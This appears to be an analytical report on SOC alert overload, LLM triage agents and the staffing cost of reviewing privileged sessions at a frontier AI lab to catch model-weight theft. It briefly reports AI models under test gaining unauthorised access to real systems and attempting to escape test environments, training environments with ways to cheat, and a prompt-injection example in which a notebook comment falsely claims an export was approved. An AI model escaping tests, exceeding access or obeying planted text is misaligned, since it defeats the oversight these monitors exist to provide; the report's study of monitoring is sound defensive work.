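Companies that sell security products often commission surveys about alerts, including three recent ones. Kohgadai's *6 Key Takeaways from the AI in SOC Survey Report* (2025), a post for the vendor Prophet Security, draws on nearly 300 respondents. TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) covers a Ponemon Institute study for the vendor Crogl. Security Boulevard's *Survey Surfaces Extent to Which Cybersecurity Teams Are Drowning in Alerts* covers a survey of 1,150 security leaders for the vendor Illumio.

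| Sponsor | What it sells | Alerts a day | How teams cope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prophet Security | AI for SOCs | 960 on average; 3,181 at large companies | About 40% of alerts not investigated |
| Crogl | AI for security operations | 4,330 on average | 63% of alerts not investigated |
| Illumio | Network security | Over 2,000 at 67% of teams | 14.1 hours a week spent on false positives |

Each survey describes a problem its sponsor's products are meant to solve. Prophet Security's respondents expect AI to handle about 60% of SOC work within three years. Illumio, which sells a tool for seeing and controlling network traffic, reports that nearly 40% of traffic lacks the context analysts need to investigate with confidence. The sponsors chose the questions, though they may have reported the answers accurately.

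The surveys may also use different definitions of an alert. The SOC that Yang and colleagues studied, with only nine staff, received about 25,000 alerts a day in the later period, 26 times Prophet Security's average. Its monitoring tool merged many alerts about scanning, in which an attacker tries many machines in turn to find a weak one. When the researchers counted a separate alert for each machine scanned, the total for the period rose from 14.4 million to 49.5 million, although the attackers' activity was the same.

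The word "investigated" is equally vague. The average organisation in Crogl's survey has seven people responsible for alerts, and they investigate 37% of 4,330 a day, or about 1,600. If all seven worked an eight-hour shift every day and did nothing else, each would have to investigate an alert about every two minutes. They may be glancing at most of the alerts, or software may be handling many of them. At Yang and colleagues' SOC, a router dealt with 45% of the alerts in the later period by blocking the addresses involved, without an analyst. A survey respondent there could have described those alerts as dealt with or as never investigated.

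In the *SANS 2025 Detection and Response Survey* (Lemon, 2025), 20% of respondents put their false-positive rate above 80%, up from 13% a year earlier, and 42% put it between 41% and 80%. Many were probably guessing, because only 43% said their organisation tracks the rate.

The SANS Institute, a training organisation, published its latest survey of SOCs in June 2026. It covered 444 practitioners and 69 security leaders, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Staffing Is Top SOC Challenge Even as AI Proliferates, Says SANS*. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) reports that practitioners most often named a lack of skilled staff as their main challenge, though only 14% did so. Asked for the single biggest barrier to making full use of their SOC, 24% of leaders chose a lack of visibility across the organisation, and only about 4%, or roughly three people, chose having too many alerts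 to investigate.

This contradicts the vendors' surveys less than it seems to, because a team with too few people also has too many alerts for the hours available, and the two complaints can describe the same overload. *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026) cites the previous year's SANS survey as finding that two-thirds of SOC teams could not keep pace. SANS has its own interest too, since it sells courses to security staff and its report urges organisations to spend more on people. Together, the surveys are reasonable evidence that overload is common, but they do not reliably show how many alerts teams receive, and they do not measure whether analysts make worse decisions.

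### Burnout and turnover

Alert fatigue could also harm a SOC by driving away experienced analysts. Alahmadi and colleagues describe how Sundaramurthy and others developed a model of analyst burnout from fieldwork in three SOCs at educational institutions. The model concentrates on management, such as how supervisors assess analysts' performance. Alahmadi and colleagues argue that validating alarms is tedious enough to cause a separate "alarm burnout", but their interviews do not compare analysts who received many alerts with those who received few.

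The surveys suggest that staff leave more because of the job as a whole than because of the alert queue. In *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025), the most common length of service among SOC staff is three to five years, and 62% say their organisation does too little to keep good people. In the 2026 survey, 26% named meaningful work as the most effective way to retain staff, 24% career progression, 16% training and 14% money. Closing false alerts all day is not very meaningful work, so alerts could still be part of the reason people leave. But these answers are about what keeps staff, and neither survey's figures show how many analysts resigned because of alerts.

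Turnover also makes desensitisation harder to identify. Alahmadi and colleagues' interviewees said that judging an alarm depends on knowing the organisation's normal activity, which takes time to learn. A SOC that loses its most experienced analysts during a busy year may therefore make worse decisions even if the remaining analysts are as attentive as before.

### Does a larger number of alerts cause worse decisions?

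The best-known case of ignored alerts fits desensitisation better than overload, though not conclusively. In 2013, attackers broke into the network of the American retailer Target and installed malware to steal customers' card data. Alahmadi and colleagues recount that a detection tool Target had bought for $1.6 million raised an alarm. Staff at Target's SOC in Bangalore noticed it and alerted the SOC in Minneapolis, which did nothing. The Bangalore staff had therefore had time to read the alarm and had taken it seriously. The Minneapolis staff may have distrusted the new tool, but the account does not establish what they were thinking. Target's security staff had also turned off the tool's automatic malware deletion.

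In Yang and colleagues' records of the database break-in, the slow response looks more like the result of a shortage of people. The attacker got in at 03:42, and the first alert came two minutes later. Over the next few hours the server set off 1,100 alerts, compared with an average of 0.14 per machine in a four-hour period. An analyst blocked the server at 07:11. It was easy to see that something was wrong with that machine, but fewer staff work at night. In the SOC's records of earlier attacks, too, more attacks began outside working hours than during them, but discoveries were most common between 8 and 10 in the morning.

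The SOC received an average of about 134,000 alerts a day until August 2020. In the later period, automatic blocking left only about 13,800 a day for people to review. The data cannot show whether this helped the SOC get better at finding attacks, because they include only 11 successful attacks from both periods together. Fewer alerts would not have helped with four of those 11, because network alerts could not have revealed them.

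Direct tests of analysts' decisions are rare. In one, *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (2026), 12 employees of one SOC decided whether real alarms from their own workplace indicated true security problems. They were right in 83% of cases but could seldom give a correct justification. This casts doubt on the idea that a written explanation shows an alert was properly reviewed. However, the overall accuracy figure does not show how many real problems the analysts missed, and the experiment was not designed to test whether they would have done worse with a longer queue.

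Ndichu and colleagues give the formal definition of declining decision quality, but their evidence of a decline is mainly analysts' own impressions, taken from Alahmadi and colleagues' interviews and from practitioners' reports. Analysts may be right that their decisions get worse, but people who feel tired at the end of a shift are likely to believe their judgement has suffered whether or not it has.

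In the laboratory experiments described earlier, people became more reluctant to report targets when targets were rare. This is indirect evidence that the proportion of real alerts may matter more than the total number. An analyst who reads 50 alerts a day, of which one in 10,000 is real, would see a real one about every 200 working days. An analyst who reads 500 a day, of which one in 100 is real, would see five real ones a day. If rarity dulls judgement more than volume does, the first analyst should do worse. In most SOCs, high volume and rarity go together, because a badly written rule both lengthens the queue and lowers the share of real alerts in it.

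A SOC could isolate the effect of queue length by randomly giving some analysts shorter queues with the same mix of alerts, and planting realistic attacks in every queue. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the share of attacks caught from 70% to 80%, it would need about 290 planted attacks in each group, or more if results varied a lot between analysts. Planting that many would also make attacks less rare, which could improve the analysts' performance.

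### Bad rules and missing context

Alahmadi and colleagues put much of the blame on the quality of alerts. Their interviewees complained about loosely written rules, which are meant to catch every variant of an attack and so go off on a wide range of activity. Some rules look for particular internet addresses, which attackers can easily change. Others search for words regardless of meaning. One customer sold furniture called a drop table, and every sale set off an alarm because "drop table" is also a database command that attackers use to delete data. The SOC could not turn the rule off because it might catch a real attack.

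Sometimes the rule is reasonable, but nobody has told the analysts about the activity that triggers it. In one SOC, analysts spent time investigating a surge of unusual network traffic that came from a newly installed security tool. Nobody had told them about the tool, and the networking team at the next desks didn't know about it either. In Yang and colleagues' data, the most persistent "attacker", active on 573 days, was a scanner that a member of the SOC had set up to test the automatic blocking and had not documented.

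Pressure from managers and customers adds alerts. Analysts at companies that sell monitoring told Alahmadi and colleagues that they pass on almost anything suspicious, because missing an attack could make them look incompetent or lead to a fine. Some SOCs also judge analysts by how many tickets they close, which encourages quick decisions whatever the length of the queue.

A manager who blames volume would hire more people, use automation to shorten the queue or let staff ignore low-severity alerts, while one who blames bad rules would rewrite them and make sure analysts hear about new tools and projects. Either approach can reduce overload, so the choice between them depends mostly on cost. If the average team in Crogl's survey doubled from seven people to 14, it could investigate 74% of its alerts instead of 37%. If half of its alerts were benign triggers that it could safely remove, the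 original seven people could also investigate 74% of the rest.

The two approaches differ more in how they affect desensitisation. Removing benign triggers would double the proportion of alerts that are real, while hiring more analysts would leave it unchanged. If analysts dismiss real alerts because nearly all the others are false, only better rules would help, though going from one real alert in 10,000 to one in 5,000 might make no noticeable difference.

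Rewriting rules has limits. Uetz and colleagues point out that some tools offer too few settings, some analysts lack the expertise to change them, and harmless activity can look identical to an attack until somebody checks further information. In such cases, a SOC may do better to rank its alerts, for example with risk-based alerting, than to keep adjusting the rules.

Shortening the queue can also remove context that analysts need. When the monitoring tool in Yang and colleagues' study merged alerts about scanning, it kept a summary but dropped the list of machines the attacker had tried. The researchers had to recover the list from connection logs, which the SOC deletes after two years. An analyst investigating an older attack would have had no way to find out which machines were involved.

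The evidence that bad rules and missing context contribute to overload is more detailed than the evidence that alert volume dulls judgement, but most of it also comes from interviews, and analysts are likely to notice a badly written rule more readily than a decline in their own attention. A manager still has good reason to start with the rules and the missing information, because fixing them reduces overload even if desensitisation is a minor problem.

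### What carries over to reviewing sessions

Most false alerts on privileged sessions would probably be benign triggers. A rule for detecting large tensor saves works correctly when it flags a researcher saving eight gigabytes for an approved project. A lab could avoid a lot of wasted work by telling reviewers when a team starts a project, changes its tools or moves its files, just as somebody should have told the SOC analysts about the new security tool.

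Each alert about a recorded session would take much longer to judge than a typical SOC alert. A reviewer who doesn't know the team would need 40 minutes per session, by the guess given earlier, which is as long as 19 alerts take at the roughly two-minute pace implied by Crogl's survey. If a SOC put both kinds of alert in the same queue and judged its analysts by the number they closed, they would have a strong incentive to rush the sessions or leave them until last. A separate queue for sessions would avoid this.

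The example lab could probably prevent overload, at least with the detector assumed earlier, because reviewing ten flagged sessions a day at 40 minutes each would take under seven hours. Desensitisation is harder to rule out, because nearly all of those sessions would be harmless. If a real theft happened only once every five years, a reviewer who stayed for three to five years might well never see one, and would recognise thefts only in planted sessions.

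Alerts about colleagues are also harder to handle automatically. Most of the attack attempts that Yang and colleagues examined were scans by strangers, and the SOC could block the addresses automatically because a mistaken block does little harm. A lab that automatically suspended researchers would disrupt their work and damage their reputations, so people would need to judge most of the alerts. SOC staff may also have little practice at suspecting colleagues. In Crowley's 2026 survey, 86% of respondents said that alerts from security software on individual machines trigger a response from their SOC, but only 27% said the same of a warning from the personnel department that someone is losing their job.

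Reviewers of colleagues may also report too little, unlike the analysts who pass on everything for fear of missing an attack. A reviewer who wrongly reports a researcher will probably hear about it within days and may have to keep working with that person, whereas a theft the reviewer dismissed might never be discovered. A lab could reduce this pressure by letting reviewers refer a session for a second look without accusing anyone, and by keeping the reviewers' names from the researcher.

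## What changes when language models read the sessions first?

Behaviour analytics can pick out an unusual session, but somebody still has to open it and work out what happened. A language model can do much of that reading and can cover every session instead of a sample. People then see only the sessions the model passes on, so they may never see a bad session that it closes. In one test on security alerts, five common ways of using a model each missed at least 40% of the attack alerts, while a more careful design missed 3%. Nearly all the attack alerts came from people probing a website for weaknesses, so the lower figure may not hold for theft of model weights.

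### How a model reviews a session

A program first splits the recording into parts. It might send a text log to the model a few dozen notebook cells at a time. For video, Citrix's *AI-powered insights for session recording* describes software that samples frames at a rate the customer sets, checks how much the picture has changed, and sends the frames in batches to a model that can interpret images. Delinea converts screenshots into text with a conventional algorithm and sends the screenshots and text to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini. According to Delinea's *Working with Iris Auditing*, its software also uses the keystrokes and a record of background processes. The process record could help the model review the script in the notebook example, which printed only "done".

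The model then labels what the user did. Delinea has 25 labels, and all except "Suspicious" describe a type of activity, such as "File Operations & Transfer". If a researcher saved eight gigabytes of tensors, the model would probably label the activity "File Operations & Transfer" whether he was doing his job or stealing them.

Next, the model writes a summary. Delinea's is one paragraph long, and Citrix's comes with a time-stamped list of key events. Citrix customers can also describe in plain language up to ten behaviours they want to find. The model turns each description into a guide to what the behaviour looks like on screen, then reports possible matches. It tags a match "Low confidence" if the activity is hard to distinguish from normal work.

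Finally, someone or something has to decide whether to close the session or pass it to a person. Both companies tell customers to keep people involved. Citrix warns that its findings do not prove that a behaviour did or did not occur, so a report with no findings does not prove that the session was harmless. A lab that lets the model close sessions anyway needs people to check a random sample of those sessions.

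Each of these steps can lose information. If the software samples one frame every ten seconds, it has a 30% chance of capturing a command that stays on screen for three seconds. If it splits a notebook log, the cell that sets the output folder may end up in a different part from the cell that saves the tensors, and the summary may then leave out the destination.

Some sessions may also never reach the model. According to Citrix's instructions, a user selects recordings and clicks "Analyze". Delinea sells analysis by the hour, and its software stops analysing new sessions when the customer's hours run out. The example lab, with 460,000 hours of recordings a year, would have to keep track of its remaining hours.

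The model also needs the same outside information as a human reviewer. Citrix lets customers describe a user's job and typical tasks, but a description such as "studies model weights" would make almost any copying of tensors look normal. The lab could instead make the model an agent by giving it tools to look up the access request and search the storage logs.

### Five common approaches and what they missed

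Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, tested how well agents decide which alerts to dismiss. They replayed four days of recorded logs from a public dataset through a working log-search system. Each agent started with one alert, chose what to search for, and either dismissed the alert or escalated it to a person. Of the 1,247 alerts in the sample, 225 came from an attack.

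All the agents used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, and had the same search tools. They differed in how they organised the work. The table shows the five common approaches, with some of the counts worked out from the published scores:

| Approach | How the agent decides | Attack alerts missed (of 225) | Harmless alerts escalated (of 1,022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes up to three searches, then decides | 91 (40.4%) | 1 (0.1%) |
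| ReAct | Uses each result to choose the next search | 116 (51.6%) | 15 (1.5%) |
| Self-Consistency | Investigates three times and takes the majority verdict | 122 (54.2%) | 3 (0.3%) |
| Self-Refine | Reviews and revises its own verdict | 115 (51.1%) | 65 (6.4%) |
| Chain-of-Verification | Writes and answers questions to check its verdict | 158 (70.2%) | 69 (6.8%) |

The simplest approach did best, even though Chain-of-Verification processed more than six times as much text per alert. Asking an agent to check its own work made its verdicts less accurate overall. Self-Refine corrected 16 wrong verdicts but made 79 correct ones wrong, usually without finding any new evidence. Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 and made 132 wrong.

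The approaches often missed different attacks. All five missed the same 26 of the 225 attack alerts (11.6%), but at least one approach escalated each of the other 199. A SOC that escalated an alert whenever any of the five did would have missed only those 26, but it would have sent 342 alerts to people, or 27% of the total.

### Why empty searches led to wrong dismissals

The five approaches together made 602 wrong dismissals, and in 211 of these the agent had found no records. ReAct dismissed 98.6% of the attack alerts when none of its searches returned any records, and 30.3% when at least one did. For Direct-Prompt, the figures were 80.0% and 27.6%.

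An empty result shows only that one search found nothing. The agent may have searched the wrong period or the wrong machine, or the attack may have left no trace except the alert. The agents still tended to treat an empty result as a sign that the alert was harmless. None of the five approaches checked whether the agent had searched enough to justify closing an alert.

Searching more didn't solve the problem. ReAct escalated 86.5% of attack alerts when every search returned something, but only 11.9% after two empty results. On the 120 attack alerts for which both methods found records, ReAct escalated 79 and Direct-Prompt escalated 85. ReAct did worse overall largely because it ended up with no records more often. These comparisons don't prove that the empty results caused the dismissals, since attacks that leave few records may be hard to recognise for other reasons.

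The mistake is easy to overlook because most alerts are harmless. Agents that found no records and dismissed the alert were right 937 times and wrong 211 times. At the example lab, such dismissals would almost always be right.

A session reviewer could make the same mistake. Suppose an agent is checking whether the eight-gigabyte tensor file left the lab. It searches the network logs for the file's name and finds nothing, because the script saved the file under another name before copying it. The agent should record that the file's whereabouts are still unknown, but it may conclude that the file never left.

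### A design with an independent challenge

Tsegai and colleagues then built a system called AIDA, which divides the work between three language-model agents and an ordinary program:

1. The Strategist chooses the searches and proposes a verdict, citing the evidence for it.
2. The program runs each search and adds the result to a permanent record, which distinguishes a search that found nothing from one that failed.
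3. The Adversary receives the verdict and the evidence, but not the Strategist's reasoning, and looks for contradictions and gaps.
4. The Judge makes the final decision or asks for another round of searches. It can escalate an alert only on concrete evidence of an attack. It can dismiss one only if there is evidence of a harmless explanation or the search was thorough enough.

On the same 1,247 alerts, AIDA missed seven of the 225 attack alerts, or 3.1%. It sent 230 alerts (18.4%) to people, largely because attacks made up 18% of the sample. Only 12 of those 230 were harmless. Each alert took 13 seconds and cost about 11 cents on average.

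With the same error rates, AIDA would catch nearly all of the example lab's ten bad sessions and flag about 2,700 harmless ones a year, or 12 per working day. Its precision would be about 0.36%, almost the same as the flagging method assumed earlier. Direct-Prompt would catch six of the ten and flag about 225 harmless sessions a year, but the 225 is very uncertain because it is based on one false alarm.

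The independent challenge seems to have reduced false alarms but not misses. The Judge overturned the Strategist's verdict 31 times, each time stopping a harmless alert from going to a person. In a smaller test on 300 alerts, the Strategist alone caught 50 of 54 attack alerts, as many as the full system, but it raised five false alarms compared with the full system's one.

The large fall in misses therefore probably came from how the Strategist investigates. It has instructions to treat dismissal as the riskier decision, to try other searches when one finds nothing, and not to take missing evidence as a sign that an alert is harmless. Tsegai and colleagues did not test these instructions separately, but a lab could add similar ones to its own system at almost no cost.

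### How far the result carries over

Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 came from web reconnaissance, in which an attacker requests many addresses on a website to find hidden pages or vulnerable software. AIDA caught 217 of them. It caught one of the other five, missing all three alerts about service scanning and one of two about privilege escalation, in which a user gains rights their account should not have. Five alerts are too few to give a reliable miss rate for these other attacks, and the overall miss rate of 3.1% is based almost entirely on reconnaissance.

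AIDA was also well prepared for this kind of attack. Tsegai and colleagues noted in its instructions that the alert's text may be the only evidence of reconnaissance, and they adjusted the system on 170 other alerts from the same four days. A researcher who copies weights under their own account does not need to scan websites.

A second test used 337 alerts from a different five-day scenario, which included password cracking and data theft. AIDA caught 19 of about 20 attack alerts and raised two false alarms. This is encouraging, but with so few attacks the 95% confidence interval for recall runs from about 76% to 99%. AIDA missed the remaining attack after searching for a web address that appeared only once in the logs, so the search returned only the original alert. All three agents agreed on the wrong verdict. A challenger that sees only the evidence the first agent collected cannot always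 tell what is missing.

AIDA's performance depends on the model it uses. With five other models, its F1 score ranged from 0.10 to 0.95. The best of them, Qwen3.5 9B, matched GPT-4.1 and did much better than a model with 13 times as many parameters, so a lab can't judge a model for this work by its size. Newer models may do better than any of these.

In both tests, another program had already flagged a suspicious event, and the agent only had to investigate it. An agent that reads a whole two-hour session must first detect that something needs investigating. Tsegai and colleagues suggest giving agents access to information such as account roles and approved maintenance, but they did not test this.

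### CORTEX and a larger workload

A system called CORTEX also divides the work between several agents. One decides which types of investigation an alert needs, others carry them out, and another combines the results. If any investigation finds cause for concern, CORTEX passes the alert to a person. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2025), in *CORTEX*, tested the system on investigations from real SOCs, covering events such as unusual logins and changes to account permissions. Four of the seven authors work for Fluency Security, a security vendor.

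| System | F1 score for alerts needing action | Reported false-positive rate | Median time per alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with tools | 0.66 | 24.9% | 45 seconds |
| CORTEX | 0.78 | 14.2% | 152 seconds |

CORTEX did better than the single agent, but at its false-positive rate of 14.2%, it would still flag about 32,700 harmless sessions a year at the example lab, or 142 per working day. This estimate may be wrong because the paper's definition of the rate is unclear. It describes cases where the system wrongly predicts that an alert needs no action, which would normally count as misses rather than false alarms. Wei and colleagues list recall as a measure but leave it out of their results table, so CORTEX's miss rate cannot be compared with AIDA's.

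Both studies found that several agents with separate roles outperformed a single agent. CORTEX provides evidence from real investigations, but Tsegai and colleagues provide much better information about misses. Neither study tested whether agents could detect file theft by someone with permission to use the files.

Models can handle the volume. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that a model had reviewed tens of millions of internal coding-agent sessions over five months and passed about 1,000 alerts to people, according to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026). The sessions were run by AI agents rather than employees, and the figures are OpenAI's own. The small number of alerts doesn't show that the model missed little, and OpenAI says it cannot yet confidently measure how much the model misses.

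### Analysts who work with AI advice

A lab can also have the model prepare each flagged session for a person, who makes the decision. In two trials, this kind of help made analysts faster and more accurate, but both times a company was testing its own product.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, ran one of them with Dropzone AI, which sells AI for investigating alerts. Help Net Security's *Your SOC is tired, AI isn’t* reports that 148 security professionals investigated alerts either with AI or by hand. Those with AI were 45–61% faster and 22–29% more accurate, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *New CSA Study Finds AI Improves Analyst Accuracy, Speed, and Consistency* (2025). The accuracy figures appear to be percentage points, since the Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue* reports that in one of the two scenarios 85% of AI-assisted answers were correct, compared with 63%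 of those reached by hand.

The other trial tested Microsoft's Security Copilot on 149 novices. Ndichu and colleagues report that novices using it worked about 26% faster and were 7% more accurate, but they give this result less weight than peer-reviewed research because Microsoft ran the trial itself and did not blind it.

A model's summaries can raise reviewers' average accuracy while making some thefts harder to recognise. Suppose reviewers working alone recognise 70% of sessions that contain a theft. With a model's summary, they recognise 95% when the summary is right and 40% when it wrongly describes the theft as routine work. If the summary is right for nine in ten of these sessions, they recognise about 90% overall. But if an insider found a method that the model describes as routine, reviewers would recognise only 40% of those thefts, compared with 70% without the model.

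### A field trial in a university SOC

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the most detailed evidence on how analysts use such advice. Two of the researchers worked as analysts in a university's SOC and built an agent that searches the logs and drafts a report on each alert. Six other analysts then used it on 108 alerts they chose themselves between April and July 2026. The US National Science Foundation and the Office of Naval Research funded the work.

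The analysts kept some or all of the agent's text in 91% of their reports, but agreed with its verdict in only 67% of cases. Most of the disagreements arose because the agent marked an alert as uncertain and the analyst reached a definite verdict. The agent marked 40 alerts as uncertain, and the analysts closed 26 of those as harmless. Fifteen of the 26 involved the same kind of network tunnel, which looks suspicious in general but is normal at a university where students run their own machines.

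The analysts never disagreed when the agent called an alert harmless, and the published counts imply that they accepted all 38 of these verdicts. Banstola and colleagues did not independently check the agent's accuracy. It may have been right every time, or the analysts may have accepted some wrong dismissals, which is the most important kind of error in session review.

The analysts did catch other mistakes. In one report, the agent named a suspicious web address that appeared in neither the alert nor any search result. The analyst discovered this only by asking where the address had come from. In another, the agent treated a malware sample mentioned in the alert's background notes as if it were on the user's computer.

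At first, analysts brought the agent only three alerts in more than four weeks. One analyst insisted on repeating its searches by hand. Use grew after the researchers had the software attach a screenshot of each search result, and in the last four weeks analysts used the agent for nearly half of the SOC's alerts. A screenshot is good evidence that a result is real, but it does not show whether the agent ran the right searches.

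The researchers estimate that the agent saved its three main users 30–50% of their time, based on the analysts' own estimates of how long they used to take. One analyst's median time was 7.6 minutes with the agent, against an estimated 15 without it. Another took 20.6 minutes with the agent, but had estimated 8 minutes without it for a routine alert and 20 to 30 for a complex one.

### Relying on a wrong summary

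In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola and colleagues cite a study by Kramer and others of 18 analysts and 50 real incidents. In that study, summaries written entirely by a model often left out critical details or contained errors. Summaries that analysts and the model wrote together took less effort and were easier to read. An omission is harder for a session reviewer to notice than an invented web address, because it leaves nothing in the summary that looks wrong.

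Security staff also worry about relying too much on language models. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations, all of whom had used the models. Given a list of five risks, including invented facts and data leaks, the practitioners rated over-reliance the highest. A few admitted that they did not always check a model's output.

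The practitioners described seven human causes of over-reliance:

- analysts with little expertise trust suggestions more than senior staff do
- constant use weakens an analyst's ability to check independently
- growing trust gradually turns into uncritical acceptance
- heavy workloads encourage shortcuts
- tired analysts think less critically
- a coherent explanation is convincing even when it is wrong
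- people feel less responsible for a decision they share with a machine

These are opinions rather than measurements, and Thurner and colleagues leave a controlled test to future research. But several of the causes would apply to someone who reads ten flagged sessions a day and finds nearly all of them harmless. The model may save the most time for reviewers from a central security office, who are also the least likely to notice a mistake in its summaries.

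Practitioners disagreed about whether explanations help. Many wanted the model to give its reasons and sources so they could check them. Others pointed out that it can cite unreliable sources or argue convincingly for a wrong answer. Links to the commands themselves are safer, provided the reviewer opens them.

Several practitioners also raised prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to the model in the text it reads. A researcher under review writes much of that text. If a comment in a notebook says that the security team approved an export, the model should look for the approval in the lab's own records.

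A lab could measure over-reliance on summaries by giving some of its planted test sessions a deliberately wrong one. Suppose reviewers catch 35 of 50 staged thefts without a summary, but only 20 of 50 similar ones when the summary describes the theft as routine. The wrong summary would have lowered detection by 30 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 11 to 49. The lab could then have reviewers read the log and record a verdict before they see the summary, though this would lose much of the time the model saves.

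## What would meaningful review cost at a frontier AI lab?

At the example lab, about four full-time staff could judge every session that a program flags, check a random sample of all sessions and handle the resulting disputes. Keeping somebody on duty at all hours would take about eight. Watching every recording would take 82 full-time staff. The two smaller figures assume that the program flags 80% of bad sessions, which nobody has shown for theft of model weights. All three figures leave out AI agents, which can work far more hours than the researchers who direct them.

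### Three targets to choose

The cost depends first on what chance the lab wants of catching a bad session. If it reviews a random 2% of sessions, it has a 1.4% chance of catching any given bad one. To raise that chance to 50%, it would have to review 71% of sessions at random, or have a program choose which ones to review.

The lab also has to decide how long a session can wait for review. A reviewer who opens it the next morning can interrupt a theft that takes weeks, but not one that takes an hour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a move towards faster review, although of sessions run by AI models rather than employees. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk tests of its models in real time, but for most it ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. After finding that models under test had gained unauthorised access to real computer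 systems, it deployed a classifier that looks for attempts to escape the test environment, blocks them before they run, ends the task and alerts a person.

Finally, the reviewers must be skilled enough to judge research work. Anthropic used automated monitors to check its training environments, the simulated tasks its models practise on, for faults such as ways to cheat. Human reviewers wrongly dismissed some of the monitors' warnings as false positives, and flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. The company is now tightening its criteria for dismissing warnings.

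### Staff needed for each policy

The table assumes that ten sessions a year are bad and that reviewers recognise 70% of the bad ones they open. For the two alert-based policies, it also assumes that the program flags eight of the ten and that each alert takes 45 minutes to judge.

| Policy | Hours a year | FTE | Bad sessions caught, on average | Hours per bad session caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
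| Watch everything at four times normal speed | 115,000 | 82 | 7 | 16,400 |
| Watch a random 2% at the same speed | 2,300 | 1.6 | 0.14 | 16,400 |
| Judge 2,300 alerts (1% false-positive rate) | 1,725 | 1.2 | 5.6 | 310 |
| Judge 11,500 alerts (5% false-positive rate) | 8,625 | 6.2 | 5.6 | 1,540 |
| Staff one seat round the clock | 8,760 | 6.3 | Depends on the alerts it receives | – |

Random sampling costs as much per bad session caught as watching everything, because it takes a fiftieth of the work and catches a fiftieth as many. The figure of seven for full viewing is probably too high, because hardly anyone could stay attentive through 1,400 hours of sped-up video a year.

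Judging alerts takes about a fiftieth of the hours per bad session caught, but only if the program's recall really is 80%. If recall were 10%, the same 1.2 FTE would catch, on average, 0.7 bad sessions out of the ten, and the lab would still see ten false alerts a day.

### What a reviewer costs

According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, the median information security analyst earned $129,180 in May 2025, and the best-paid tenth earned more than $199,850. In the information industry, the median was $138,650. At that wage, judging the 2,300 alerts would cost $171,000 a year and watching everything would cost $11.4 million.

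A frontier lab would pay much more. TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* reports from the company's stock-market filing that Anthropic spent $1.711 billion on about 5,300 employees in its latest quarter, including benefits and payroll taxes. An estimated $1.1 billion of that was stock. At that rate, each employee costs about $1.29 million a year with stock and $461,000 without it. Anthropic has been growing fast, so dividing by a recent headcount probably understates the cost per person. But the average includes highly paid researchers, and a security analyst may cost less.

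At $461,000 per full-time equivalent (FTE), the 1.2 FTE for alerts would cost $570,000 a year. Staffing one seat round the clock would cost $2.9 million a year, and watching everything would cost $38 million. Including stock compensation would make each figure 2.8 times as high.

Official pay data suggest that people who can read research code cost little more than security analysts. The median computer and information research scientist earns $140,300, about 1% more than a security analyst in the information industry. But this category covers computer scientists of every kind, and frontier labs compete for a small share of them.

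A reviewer who understands the research may be worth a much higher salary because she works faster. If the earlier guesses are right, someone who knows the team reviews the afternoon notebook session in ten minutes, while someone from a central office takes forty. The lab could then pay the first reviewer four times as much per hour without spending more on the review.

The lab could also ask ten trusted researchers to each judge one flagged session per working day. At 20 minutes per session, this would take 767 hours a year in total, or 0.55 FTE. But ten more people would learn what the program flags, and one of them could be the insider.

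The program itself should be cheap at this scale. AIDA, the multi-agent system described earlier, cost about 11 cents per alert. At that price, reading all 230,000 sessions would cost $25,300 a year. A two-hour session contains far more text than an alert, but even ten times the price would bring the total to only $253,000. That is less than Anthropic's average cost per employee, excluding stock.

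### Which assumptions matter most

Starting from the 1.2 FTE needed to judge alerts, the next table changes one assumption at a time:

| Assumption | Low value | FTE | High value | FTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 0.1% | 0.12 | 14.2% | 17.5 |
| Researchers with access | 100 | 0.25 | 2,970 | 7.3 |
| Minutes per alert | 7.6 | 0.2 | 120 | 3.3 |
| Reviewing hours per FTE | 1,700 | 1.0 | 1,100 | 1.6 |

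The false-positive rate matters most. Both values come from published tests on security alerts. The simplest agent in the study by Tsegai and colleagues had a rate of 0.1% but missed 40% of attack alerts. CORTEX had a reported rate of 14.2%, though the paper's definition is unclear. A lab can always lower its false-positive rate by making the program less sensitive, so a staffing cost means little unless the recall is given too.

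The number of researchers with access is also very uncertain. Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*, which summarises a report by the Anthropic Institute, puts technical staff at 56% of Anthropic's employees. That would be about 2,970 people, about six times the example lab's 500 researchers. The number of Anthropic staff who can access model weights is not public. If all 2,970 worked with weights as often as the example lab's researchers, judging the alerts would take 7.3 FTE.

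The 45 minutes per alert is a guess, and the available measurements are shorter. In the university trial described earlier, one analyst's median time was 7.6 minutes and another's was 20.6, both with help from an AI agent. Those were ordinary security alerts, which would rarely require a reviewer to trace a variable back through an afternoon's notebook cells. The table's high value is the time needed to watch a whole session at normal speed.

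The number of bad sessions hardly affects the total cost of review, because reviewers spend almost all their time on harmless ones. But it does affect the cost of each bad session caught. If there were only one every five years, judging the alerts would cost about $5 million per catch, using Anthropic's average cost without stock. Whether that is worth paying depends on how much a stolen model would harm the lab and everyone else.

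### Paying for speed

Keeping one person on duty at all hours takes 6.3 FTE, even if no alerts arrive. With 2,300 alerts a year, whoever is on duty would spend about 20% of their time judging alerts and could spend the rest on the random sample.

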